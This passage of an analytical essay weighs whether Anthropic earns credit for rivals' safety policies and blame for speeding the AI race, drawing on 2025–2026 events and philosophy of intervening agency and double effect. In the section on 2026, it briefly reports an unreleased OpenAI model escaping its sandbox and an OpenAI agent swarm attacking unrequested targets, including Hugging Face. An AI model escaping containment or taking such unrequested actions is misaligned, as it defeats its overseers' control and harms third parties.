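But that argument is about Anthropic leaving the field, and the original question was about it entering. Its arrival could have sped up every developer even if its departure in 2026 would do little to slow them down. Amodei's own comparison is with a world in which Anthropic does not exist, so he needs an argument about the effect of its founding in 2021.

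Every company, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, can also reply that AI would advance as fast without it. Each may be right, although together they set the pace. As with the two factories, no one is to blame under the strict test. That is a good reason to use the looser test for speed, provided it is also used for safety policies, where Anthropic and several others would get credit. How large a share each company should bear is a separate question.

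The arguments above don't rule out the more modest claim that Anthropic changed how its rivals build AI more than how fast they build it, but only evidence can show whether it did.

### Who published a safety policy, and when

Safety policies are the best-documented safer response, because companies publish and date them. Anthropic's came first among the large developers.

| Developer | First policy | Months after Anthropic's | What else was pushing |
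|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | – | METR was promoting the idea |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | 3 | METR's work; the British government's request before its AI summit |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | 8 | The Seoul summit, held days later |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | 17 | A deadline that Meta had accepted in Seoul |

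Nobody disputes that Anthropic published its policy first, but this is weak evidence that it caused the others to follow. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed and promoted the basic idea of such policies in 2023, so Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been acting on its suggestion. That autumn the British government also asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before it hosted the first international AI safety summit. OpenAI announced in late October, about five weeks after Anthropic published, that it was preparing a policy. That was enough time for OpenAI to react to Anthropic, but it may have started work before Anthropic published.

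In May 2024, sixteen companies, including all four in the table, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris one. The deadline explains Meta's timing much better than Anthropic's example does, since Meta still had no policy well over a year after Anthropic introduced one.

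Legislation came too late to have forced any of the four first policies, though the companies could see European regulation coming. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, became law that September and took effect in January 2026. A developer covered by SB 53 must now have a framework whatever Anthropic does, so by the strict test Anthropic can claim little credit for the fact that its rivals still have one.

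Anthropic may have influenced some government measures, though, so they are not necessarily competing explanations. At Seoul, the companies promised to define levels of risk they considered intolerable, say how they would stay below them, and hold a model back if they could not. Anthropic had published something similar eight months earlier. If officials took the idea from Anthropic, then Anthropic influenced Meta through the Seoul commitments, much as Amodei hoped when he spoke of voluntary policies leading to binding ones. But officials could also have taken it from METR.

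There is a fairly good case that Anthropic led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt safety policies sooner and influenced the form of those policies. The case that it directly influenced Meta is weak. At least one of the three would probably have a policy today even if Anthropic had never written one.

### What rivals did not copy

A published policy matters only if it changes what a company does. Many readers took Anthropic's original policy to mean that the company would stop training or releasing models when its safeguards fell short, even if it had to do so alone. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models are now among the recommendations.

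The employee who led the revision explained it in a personal post the same day. Much of the most promising regulation, the employee wrote, consists largely of requiring developers to have a policy of this sort, but no government had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause under given conditions. The employee did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and thought that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. The post's clearest example of success was at Anthropic, where the policy had pushed many teams to work together on stopping people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

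The form of the policy therefore spread much further than any willingness to stop. The employee had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, though, and wrote that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. Anthropic could also argue that publishing a framework lets outsiders hold a company to it, which is a real gain. But a defender who counts three rival policies as three safer responses should say how much each one lowered the risk, and there is very little public evidence about that.

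The policies also show how a riskier response could spread. From the beginning, Anthropic reserved the right to revise its main commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These clauses make it harder to dismiss the idea that Anthropic could lead a rival to lower its standards, though they do not prove that it ever has.

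### Evidence that rivals hurried

METR's assessment is the most careful recent study of acceleration at Anthropic, but it does not prove that Anthropic sped up the race, though people may be tempted to cite it that way. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team worked on the assessment for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team studied internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee survey results, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

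The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble most research.

METR measured Anthropic but not its rivals, which is the main limit on using its finding to assign blame. The finding supports the first step of the critics' argument, that Anthropic has been moving faster. The critics still need evidence that OpenAI or Google noticed and did something riskier as a result. The finding may also help Anthropic's defence a little. If most of the speed-up comes from using AI to do AI research, and every leading company has capable models of its own, then rivals could have sped up the same way without prompting from Anthropic.

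The evidence for the second step is mostly testimony, such as Zarkesh's letter. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field counts for more than most because it goes against his company's interest, but he gives no example of a rival that changed its plans. The employees who signed the July statement work at several companies and should know whether they feel competitive pressure, but they did not say where it comes from. The best evidence of a specific riskier decision is still Hao's account of the rumour that hastened ChatGPT's release, and that rumour was about a launch Anthropic had not planned.

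The public record contains more evidence of safer responses than of riskier ones. Part of that difference exists because companies announce safety policies but don't announce that they cut a round of testing from six weeks to two because Claude was doing well. Public documents would therefore show many safer responses and few riskier ones whatever the truth is. This doesn't show that undocumented riskier responses exist, but it does make the lack of documented rushing weaker evidence that rivals didn't rush than a lack of published safety policies would be that they had none.

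Companies also dislike admitting that they copied a competitor, which hides some of Anthropic's good influence too. For evidence of that influence, Anthropic's defenders rely on Amodei's word. He reports that when recruits tell the companies they rejected that a particular responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies take more interest in it "almost without fail". He does not say how many went on to adopt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what recruits value. Even then, Anthropic would have caused the change, but indirectly, and not by showing that the practice was worth copying.

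The evidence suggests that competitors in general very likely push each other towards both caution and haste, and that Anthropic has quite likely contributed to both. The sizes of these effects are unclear, especially for haste. As Mowshowitz puts it, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and it leads others to do both.

### Who followed whom in 2026

The proposals to slow down that Anthropic and OpenAI made in late 2026 are a good test case because they came close together and both chief executives discussed their reasons. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, and OpenAI proposed shared limits in November. The full order of events reflects less well on Anthropic than these two dates alone, which might suggest that it led and OpenAI followed.

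OpenAI had begun responding to safety concerns before Amodei's essay came out. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a system. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 10 September the company called for compulsory testing, independent assessment and checks before release. By the following day, there were reports that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connected this with employee resignations, warnings from former researchers and security incidents.

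*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply to Amodei's essay. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier, but added that this had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". So OpenAI would probably have called for a slower pace even without the essay.

Altman treated one item differently. Amodei had committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Within about a day, Altman called this a great idea, acknowledged where it came from, and wrote, "we will do the same." This is one of the clearest cases of a rival adopting a precaution because a safety-focused entrant did so first. It is still only a promise, and by Amodei's account a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry.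 If OpenAI keeps its promise, the accord may turn out to have also been enough on its own to bring that about, but it was not the reason Altman gave in September.

OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind, and one was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. OpenAI deserves no credit for this failure, even though it helped to make Anthropic more cautious. But if OpenAI's August pause made it easier for Anthropic to slow down later, OpenAI earned the kind of credit that Anthropic claims for itself.

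On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. According to ABC News, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial when competitors were so close. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had also introduced a fourteen-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, and asked whether anyone else would do the same.

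That same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the idea a week earlier, so it was almost certainly not a reply to Amodei's second essay. It is also hard to say who started the wider discussion. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals that the industry had already been discussing.

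When OpenAI announced its slowdown in August, not everyone joined in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was arguing at the time that the real danger lay in concentrating AI in a few companies, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). A company with that view has no reason to copy another's pause and may see it as an opportunity.

The two companies' reasons for wanting shared rules are also evidence about whether they hurry each other. OpenAI wants the rules so that cautious laboratories are not left behind, and Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei wants developers to have time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Both companies are describing pressure from competitors, and each is one of the other's strongest competitors. If Anthropic's speed is part of why the pause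 hurt OpenAI's competitive position, then Anthropic was making caution harder for OpenAI in the same month that it gave OpenAI a precaution to copy.

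## Does a rival's free choice cut the link, and can it cut only one?

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had given OpenAI a precaution to copy and, quite likely, some reason to hurry. OpenAI's executives still had to decide whether to copy the precaution and whether to hurry. An entrant can take credit for the precaution and use its rival's freedom to avoid blame for the hurry only if that freedom matters more for the hurry than for the precaution.

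*Intervening agency* is another agent's free choice that comes between a person's act and its result. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, sets three conditions for it where the result is a harm. The first person's act must make it significantly more likely that a second person will voluntarily do something harmful. Without that act, the second person would not have done it and the harm would not have happened. The first person must also know both of these things, or be in a position to know them. In the main example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and wrecks some property. The worker meets all three conditions despite not wanting anyone to drive the bulldozer.

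An entrant whose launch leads a rival to skip safety tests meets these conditions if the rival would otherwise have run the tests and the entrant could have foreseen that it would skip them. Anthropic may not have been able to foresee the response to the 2022 rumour about Claude. If a rival had several reasons to hurry, each sufficient on its own, the but-for condition is not met, and Bazargan-Forward deliberately leaves such cases aside. The definition covers only harm, but it can easily be extended to benefits. If OpenAI wrote a safety policy because Anthropic had, and Anthropic could foresee that it would, then the benefit came about through OpenAI's free choice, just as the damage came about through the vandal's.

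In cases of harm, courts in the English-speaking world accept versions of what Bazargan-Forward calls the voluntary intervention principle. Its best-known wording is in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. They hold that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, provided that the two are not acting together and that the second either intends the harm or recklessly risks it.

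Many people share the intuition behind the rule, but it is hard to justify. Bazargan-Forward quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who called its origin "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called it an intuition that still lacks a foundation. An entrant that relies on the intuition needs to justify it and show that the justification supports screening off blame without also screening off credit.

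### Three reasons a free choice might screen someone off

Some philosophers have held that nothing outside a person causes that person's free acts. If so, no rumour about Claude caused OpenAI's executives to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic is not to blame for the release. But those executives also wrote their safety policy freely, so Anthropic did not cause that either, and a "race to the top" could never happen. Amodei's remark that Anthropic had often caused other companies to follow it would be false whatever those companies had done.

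The view has few defenders. Bazargan-Forward attributes it to the medieval theologian Duns Scotus and to Jean-Paul Sartre, and notes that nearly everyone else who believes in undetermined free will accepts that other people affect what we consider when we decide. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, adds that the view makes even asking for directions hard to understand. If a stranger tells you that the station is on the left and you turn left, the stranger's answer helped to cause your turn, although you were free to ignore it. An entrant might instead say that it influences its rivals without causing what they do. It could then claim credit for influencing their policies, but it would also have influenced their haste.

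A more popular reason is that each person is responsible only for their own choices. The philosopher Hywel Lewis wrote in 1948 that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct, and that he considered no ethical principle more certain. If he was right, Anthropic gets neither credit nor blame for what OpenAI does.

Blomberg accepts the sensible core of Lewis's principle, that nobody becomes guilty because of someone else's bad attitudes. But the worker in the bulldozer case has to answer for leaving the keys, which was wrong partly because of what somebody else might do. Likewise, an entrant can answer for its decision to launch a model, judged partly by how the entrant could expect rivals to react. If it published a safety policy hoping that others would copy it, that hope is part of what makes publishing admirable.

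In *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, Talbert (2024) goes further than Lewis's principle requires and argues that the results of an act never add to anyone's blame, even when no other person comes between the act and its results. Talbert holds that blame is fitting when someone shows too little regard for others, which lies in their motives and intentions. A bad result may draw attention to the fault but doesn't make it worse. On this view, an entrant could deserve blame for being callous about the risk of a race, but would deserve no additional blame if the race took place. Finding out who copied whom and who hurried would be irrelevant to deciding who deserves what.

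Talbert applies the same reasoning to praise. Anthropic could deserve praise for wanting other companies to be safer, and it would deserve just as much if they had all ignored it. A company that adopts this view to escape blame for the race can't also claim its rivals' safety policies as an achievement.

Blomberg, citing earlier critics such as Michael Zimmerman (*Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility*, 1985), rejects the "pie model", the idea people sometimes have that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Two people who set out together to burn down a barn are each more than half as guilty as someone who does it alone. Under the pie model, if OpenAI were fully to blame for rushing out a product, none of the blame would be left for Anthropic. OpenAI could also take all the credit for its own safety policy and leave Anthropic none.

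### Are free choices too unpredictable?

The remaining reason is about probability. Free people are hard to predict, and Kadish observed that harm becomes less likely when it depends on a second person's decision. Bazargan-Forward expresses this as a multiplication. Suppose launching a model adds 40 percentage points to the chance that a rival cuts its testing short, and cutting testing short adds 10 points to the chance of a serious accident. The rival's decision adds 10 points of risk, but the launch adds only 4 (40% of 10), because it does harm only if the rival responds that way.

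The rival's free choice is a good reason to judge the rival more harshly than the entrant. It reduces the entrant's blame for bad results without removing it, and it reduces the entrant's credit for good results in the same way. If publishing a safety policy makes a rival 40 percentage points more likely to adopt one, the expected benefit of publishing is only 40% of the benefit of the rival adopting one.

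The entrant doesn't always impose less risk than the person who responds to it. A referee gave Bazargan-Forward a counterexample in which an act could set off either of two people. It is 95% likely to set off the first, who would then be 95% likely to cause harm, and 5% likely to set off the second, who would then be only 5% likely to cause harm. The original act carries a risk of about 90%, but if the second person responds, that person imposes a risk of only 5%. An entrant with several rivals may be in this position, nearly certain that one of them will rush but with no idea which.

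Predictability could separate the two effects, because some responses are easier to foresee than others, though probably not in the entrant's favor. If the market rewards risk-taking, as Amodei believes, people should expect a rival to hurry and be surprised when it copies an expensive precaution. If surprise weakens responsibility, the entrant loses more credit than blame.

### Stringer, Omar and Mouzone

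Blomberg argues that a free choice does not by itself cut an earlier person's link to the outcome, using an example with names from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. Stringer would escape conviction in every legal system that Blomberg knows of.

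In a companion story, Stringer pulls the trigger himself, again with an 80% chance of success. Blomberg finds no difference between the two stories that affects how much Stringer is to blame. In each, Stringer directly controls only a small movement, of his lips or his finger, and not what follows. In each, he also intends Mouzone's death, foresees roughly how it will happen, and causes it in that way. Blomberg thinks this is enough to make Stringer fully blameworthy, whether he acts through another person or fires the gun himself, and Omar is fully blameworthy too.

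One objection is that people are less reliable than bullets, since Omar might have noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Some philosophers therefore hold that responsibility for a result belongs to the person whose intention or behaviour most reliably brings it about, here Omar. Blomberg replies that Omar may be so vengeful that hardly anything would stop him. Reliability also seems to be the wrong test, because someone whose absurdly complicated machine kills as planned is still a murderer, even if the slightest mishap could have stopped it. Responsibility depends instead on whether Stringer could intend and foresee the result, and Blomberg again cites Zimmerman in support.

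Blomberg also compares the truthful Stringer with one who lies to Omar, inventing evidence that Mouzone committed a murder. Many people who would excuse the truthful Stringer would blame the liar, perhaps because the deception makes Omar's choice less free. But the truthful Stringer may be just as sure of how Omar will react, and if he is, Blomberg sees no reason to excuse him. Even if Omar is less guilty when deceived, that would leave room for Stringer's guilt only if the pie model were correct.

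Anthropic differs from Stringer in that nobody accuses it of wanting OpenAI to skip safety tests. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or carelessly brings about another person's wrongdoing can also be blameworthy for it, but less than fully. So we can't use the story to determine how much blame an entrant deserves for haste that it foresaw but did not want. But OpenAI's executives were no freer than Omar, so if Anthropic deserves less blame than Stringer, the reason seems to be its intentions. Blomberg leaves praise out of the argument.

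### A discount for going through someone else

People tend to be more lenient towards those who act through somebody else. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, had 64 people play a game for real money in groups of four. The first player had $10 and could keep between $5 and all of it, with the rest going to a poorer player who had no say. The first player could instead sell the right to divide the money to an intermediary for between $5 and $10. The intermediary had to accept the sale and keep at least the price, but could keep more. The fourth player, the punisher, could then take away as much of the first player's money as they liked, at no cost to themselves.

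Punishers took an average of $5.22 from an owner who kept all $10. When the owner sold the right for $10, the poorer player still got nothing, but punishers took $4.30, about 18% less. The gap was smaller when the owner made less profit. For a profit of $9, punishers took $4.00 from an owner who kept the money directly and $3.59 from one who sold to an intermediary who made nothing on the deal. For a profit of $7, there was practically no difference.

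The discount also applied to good deeds. In a separate study, Coffman found that people rewarded charitable giving less when a description drew more attention to the intermediary organisation. The two versions shown to donors described the same gift in slightly different words. One invited them to buy mosquito nets for pregnant women in Kenya and mentioned the charity only in brackets, while the other invited them to give the charity money so that it could buy the nets. Credit and blame both shrink, but a game about keeping money and a survey about mosquito nets are too different to show whether they shrink by the same proportion.

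The game is weaker evidence about free choice than it may seem, because an intermediary who has paid $10 for the right to divide $10 must keep all of it. The original owner effectively makes the decision, yet punishers still punished the owner less. Coffman attributes this to the distance that an intermediary puts between a wrongdoer and the result. Merely involving another person doesn't seem to be enough to reduce punishment, though. In a variant of the game, owners divided the money themselves and could then permit a third player to take some of the poorer player's share. Among owners who had kept $10, punishers took $4.08 from those who refused permission and $3.67 from those who gave permission to a player who then took nothing, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

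People may be wrong to judge in the way these results describe. Coffman also found that players who had sold the right themselves tended to be more lenient towards other sellers. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious when people who run AI companies emphasise that their rivals make their own decisions.

### Suppose only wrongful choices count

A safety-focused developer can consistently say that a rival's free choice cuts the link between the developer and the outcome only when that choice is wrongful. Hart and Honoré's principle applies to a second person who intends harm or recklessly risks it, and a rival that copies a safety policy does neither. The developer would then keep its credit for the copied policy but would not be blamed if a rival recklessly rushed out a product.

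The legal wording does not establish this. Criminal courts punish people but don't praise them, so nobody writing a rule about when someone escapes criminal responsibility would need to mention good results. Someone can also escape criminal responsibility and still deserve blame, as Stringer does. And the principle applies only if the second person's choice is informed. If Karen Hao's account is right, OpenAI's executives rushed ChatGPT out because of a false belief about Anthropic's plans, so the principle may not cover even that decision.

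The entrant therefore needs a moral reason for treating wrongful choices differently. Perhaps people are entitled to rely on one another to behave decently. A shopkeeper who had to treat every customer as a possible murderer could not sell kitchen knives. But this entitlement ends when there are clear signs of trouble. In Bazargan-Forward's example, a gun dealer sells a rifle despite suspecting that the customer wants it for a crime, and shares responsibility when the customer, an assassin aiming at a politician, kills a bystander. Anthropic's leaders have said for years that competition pushes AI companies to take risks, so they can hardly say that they relied on their competitors to resist that pressure.

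Many people nonetheless find it natural to excuse someone because of another person's wrongdoing. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) begins with the 1870 case of *Carter v. Towne*, in which the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get at it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court decided that the seller had not caused the injury, because the mother and aunt had acted negligently and not just freely.

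Kominsky and colleagues explain such judgements by the alternatives people imagine. We more readily call something a cause if it would have been enough to produce the result even in slightly different circumstances. When somebody behaves badly, we easily imagine them behaving properly. If the mother and aunt had hidden the gunpowder well, the sale would not have led to an injury, so the sale looks less like the cause. If they had done nothing wrong, we would have less reason to imagine them acting differently.

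They tested this on stories about two people whose actions together produced a neutral result. Sue always did the same harmless thing, but Bill did something wrong in only one version. Sixty people recruited online rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that Sue had caused the result. They saw Sue as less of a cause when Bill had behaved wrongly, even though nothing bad came of it. *Causal supersession* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) had also reported this effect.

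This fits the view that a wrongful choice has a special effect, but it only partly helps the entrant. One person's wrongdoing lowers the other's causal rating whether or not the result is bad. If a rival stole Anthropic's unpublished safety research and used it to make its own models safer, the theft should weaken Anthropic's claim to have caused the improvement. The effect also depends on how the two actions combine. Kominsky and colleagues predict that one person's wrongdoing will make no difference to the other's rating if either action would have been enough on its own, and their third experiment supported this. So if an entrant and a rival each release something dangerous enough to cause a disaster by itself, the rival's wrongdoing does not lower the entrant's rating.

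Kominsky and colleagues found the same effect when someone breaks a norm that isn't moral, and they expect it when someone merely does something unusual, because we then imagine them doing the usual thing. In an industry where most companies hurry, a rival that copies a costly precaution is behaving unusually. If its behaviour is surprising enough, people may see the entrant as less of a cause of the precaution and give it less credit, just as they blame it less when a rival does wrong.

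### When both companies are racing

Suppose, though, that the entrant is right and only a rival's wrongful choices shield it from blame. It must then say that its rivals do wrong when they race. But the entrant is racing too, as Calvin's list of Anthropic's spending suggests. If racing is wrong, Anthropic escapes blame for what OpenAI does only by exposing itself to the same charge over its own conduct.

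The entrant could reply that racing is justified when others would race anyway and leaving the field to them would be worse. OpenAI's founders thought something like this about Google. If the argument is good, OpenAI can now use it about Anthropic, and Google can use it about both. But then these rivals may be doing nothing wrong when they race, in which case the entrant can't avoid responsibility for their racing by pointing to their wrongful choices.

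The entrant may even be more open to blame if its rivals are innocent. When someone shouts "fire" as a joke in a crowded theatre and people injure one another running for the exits, we blame the joker more because running was reasonable. An AI company may have a much better reason for its conduct than the joker had, but it would have to give that reason. It could not excuse itself by pointing to the free choices of people who responded reasonably.

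The entrant's best answer is that a developer can race without being reckless. An entrant that moves quickly while testing its models thoroughly can condemn a rival that moves quickly by skipping the tests. Anthropic's delay in releasing its Mythos-class models is some evidence that it acts on this distinction.

This answer resolves the dilemma for some responses. If Anthropic is careful and a rival drops its safety reviews to catch up, the rival commits a wrong that Anthropic does not, which could in principle relieve Anthropic of some blame. But a rival can also respond by releasing its next model sooner and testing it as thoroughly as Anthropic would. That rival is no more careless than Anthropic, yet it may still raise the risk by leaving everyone less time to learn how to control powerful systems. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and a careful company can add to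 that acceleration as easily as a careless one.

It is also hard to draw the line between careful and careless racing fairly, especially for a company with a motive to think badly of its competitors, as Zarkesh described. Suppose Anthropic relaxes a requirement because competitors have not kept to a similar one, and OpenAI then relaxes one in response. Clauses in both companies' policies have allowed such changes. If Anthropic's decision was reasonable flexibility, it is hard to see why OpenAI's should count as reckless enough to clear Anthropic of blame for it. If OpenAI's decision was reckless, Anthropic's may have been too. Competitive pressure might also make OpenAI's choice less than fully free, in which case even a reckless decision would do less to reduce Anthropic's blame.

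### Leaving the keys in the bulldozer

Even a plainly reckless choice by a rival does not always relieve the entrant of blame. The law commonly makes an exception when the original act was negligent because someone was likely to intervene. In the bulldozer case, leaving the keys in the ignition overnight is careless only because someone might use them. If the vandal's free and wrongful choice excused the worker, nobody could ever be at fault for leaving keys in a bulldozer.

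Bazargan-Forward gives a more extreme case. A man too lazy to dispose of his gun collection properly throws the guns out of his car window while driving through a dangerous neighbourhood. He doesn't want anyone to use them, but a criminal picks one up and commits a murder. It would be absurd to say that the murderer's free choice clears the driver. To show this, Bazargan-Forward imagines that somebody could still prevent the murder, but only by hurting a person other than the murderer. It would be permissible to hurt the driver much more seriously than a random passer-by.

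The exception closely fits Amodei's explanation that Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 for fear of starting an arms race. If releasing it would have been careless because rivals were likely to respond by racing, their recklessness could not have excused Anthropic, just as the vandal's act does not excuse the worker. The same applies to any later launch that was careless because of how rivals would probably respond.

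This applies only if the launch was careless, which a critic has to show separately. A foreseeable bad reaction doesn't prove carelessness, because people often do acceptable things knowing that somebody may react badly. But the wrongful-choice defence fails for launches that were careless in this way, which are the cases where the entrant most needs it.

### How a reckless rival wrongs the entrant

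An entrant may still feel that a reckless rival has wronged it, and Bazargan-Forward argues that this is correct. Most writers on intervening agency ask whether the vandal's choice makes the worker less blameworthy, but Bazargan-Forward concludes that using the worker's mistake makes the vandal more blameworthy. The vandal who takes the bulldozer wrongs the owners of the damaged property and also wrongs the worker, by making the worker accountable for the damage.

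A person is "accountable" for a harm, as the word is used here, if others may make that person bear costs to prevent it or to compensate its victims. Suppose the worker remembers the keys that night, turns on a security camera and sees the vandal walking towards the bulldozer. The worker has already made the mistake, but the vandal will decide whether it becomes a contribution to a crime. The worker has no such power over the vandal and has only provided an opportunity. After the arrest, the worker can fairly complain that the vandal made them a contributor to the theft, but the vandal cannot complain that the worker made them steal.

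The argument applies better to some rivals of an AI company than to others, because it depends on the wrongdoer using someone's act for a wrongful end that the person rejects. A developer that trained a dangerous model on Claude's outputs against Anthropic's wishes would be using Anthropic's work much as the vandal uses the keys. A rival that cuts its testing because Claude is selling well is only reacting to Anthropic, and it is less clear that the rival uses Anthropic for anything. Bazargan-Forward doesn't distinguish between giving people the means to do wrong and giving them a motive, but suspects that the difference matters.

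Where the argument works, it increases the rival's blame without reducing the entrant's. Bazargan-Forward compares the vandal with the wind in another version of the story, where the worker forgets to lock the parking brake on a night of forecast gales and the wind pushes the bulldozer into somebody's property. Nobody has wronged the worker in this version, but the worker's carelessness is no worse. Replacing the wind with a vandal adds a second wrongdoer without changing the worker's mistake. All else being equal, a reckless rival is therefore more to blame than the entrant that prompted it, but only because the rival has committed an additional wrong.

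The entrant might not even be in a position to complain. Bazargan-Forward thinks the murderer also wronged the man who threw his guns out of the car, but that the man would be hypocritical to protest to the murderer after taking such a pointless risk. A more careful entrant could complain to its rival without hypocrisy. But its complaint would be that the rival had made it accountable for a harm, so it could not also tell the victims that it was not accountable. Bazargan-Forward thinks that if the vandal escapes, the people whose property was damaged may demand compensation from the worker.

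## Intended good, foreseen harm, and the different standards for praise and blame

In Blomberg's story, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, but even Anthropic's critics don't say that the company wants OpenAI to skip safety tests. Amodei's stated aim, as Constantin quotes it, is to "raise the bar for the entire industry". An entrant can therefore defend itself by appealing to its intentions instead of its rivals' free choice. It can argue that it deserves credit for the safer responses because it aimed at them, and no blame for the riskier ones because it merely foresaw them.

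Anyone who makes this defence concedes that the entrant knew what might happen. Amodei could hardly deny it, since Karpf quotes him warning in September 2026 that companies competing for profit can end up in a race to the bottom that adds to the danger from AI, and Amodei has since admitted that being ahead accelerates the field. The remaining dispute is whether someone can be to blame for a harm they expected but didn't want.

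### Two bombers and four conditions

An effect is *intended* if the agent is trying to bring it about, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It is merely *foreseen* if the agent expects it but isn't aiming at it. A rough test is whether the plan would have failed without the effect. By this test, Anthropic intends other companies to copy its practices, because its plan for a race to the top would have failed if none had. By the same test, it doesn't intend them to hurry because of Claude, since the plan would have gone better than planned if none had.

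The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the distinction with two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The other attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Many people think that only the second may be acting permissibly. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, turns this judgement into a rule. An act with one good and one bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

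- The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a safety-focused entrant can probably meet the conditions that it intend only the good effect and that the harm not be the means to that good. One company's skipped safety test does not cause another company to write a safety policy. The condition that the act itself be permissible depends on whether it is acceptable to build the technology at all, which is a separate dispute. The condition that the good be large enough to justify the harm is difficult because the entrant has to compare the size of the two effects, and there is very little evidence about how much haste Anthropic has caused.

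The doctrine's fourth condition keeps it from excusing every side effect. For example, doctors may not treat kidney stones with potentially lethal doses of opiates, even if they intend only to relieve the pain. One traditional version also requires agents to avoid the bad effect if they can get the good one without it. The philosopher Michael Walzer goes further and requires agents to minimize the foreseen harm, even if this means taking more risk themselves or giving up some of the benefit.

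For an entrant, Walzer's condition means giving up sales or part of its lead to reduce the pressure on its rivals. Anthropic has done some of this. It held Claude back in 2022 and says it rarely publishes work on making models more capable. Its delay in releasing Mythos-class models is a less clear example, because the purpose was to prevent cyberattacks, not to reduce pressure on rivals. If an entrant could spread most of its good practices from slightly behind the frontier, Walzer's condition would count heavily against operating at the frontier.

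If an entrant meets every condition, its launch was permissible, and it would be hard to blame it for the haste that followed. It can then consistently claim credit without accepting blame, whether or not the rival acted freely. But this depends on the good having been worth the harm, which the entrant has to show. The second bomber is in the same position. People whose relatives died in the raid can ask what the target was and why it mattered enough. A good answer would clear the bomber of blame, but the doctrine doesn't excuse the bomber from giving one. An entrant likewise has to account for haste it foresaw, even if it turns out not to be at fault.

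### Why carelessness earns blame but no praise

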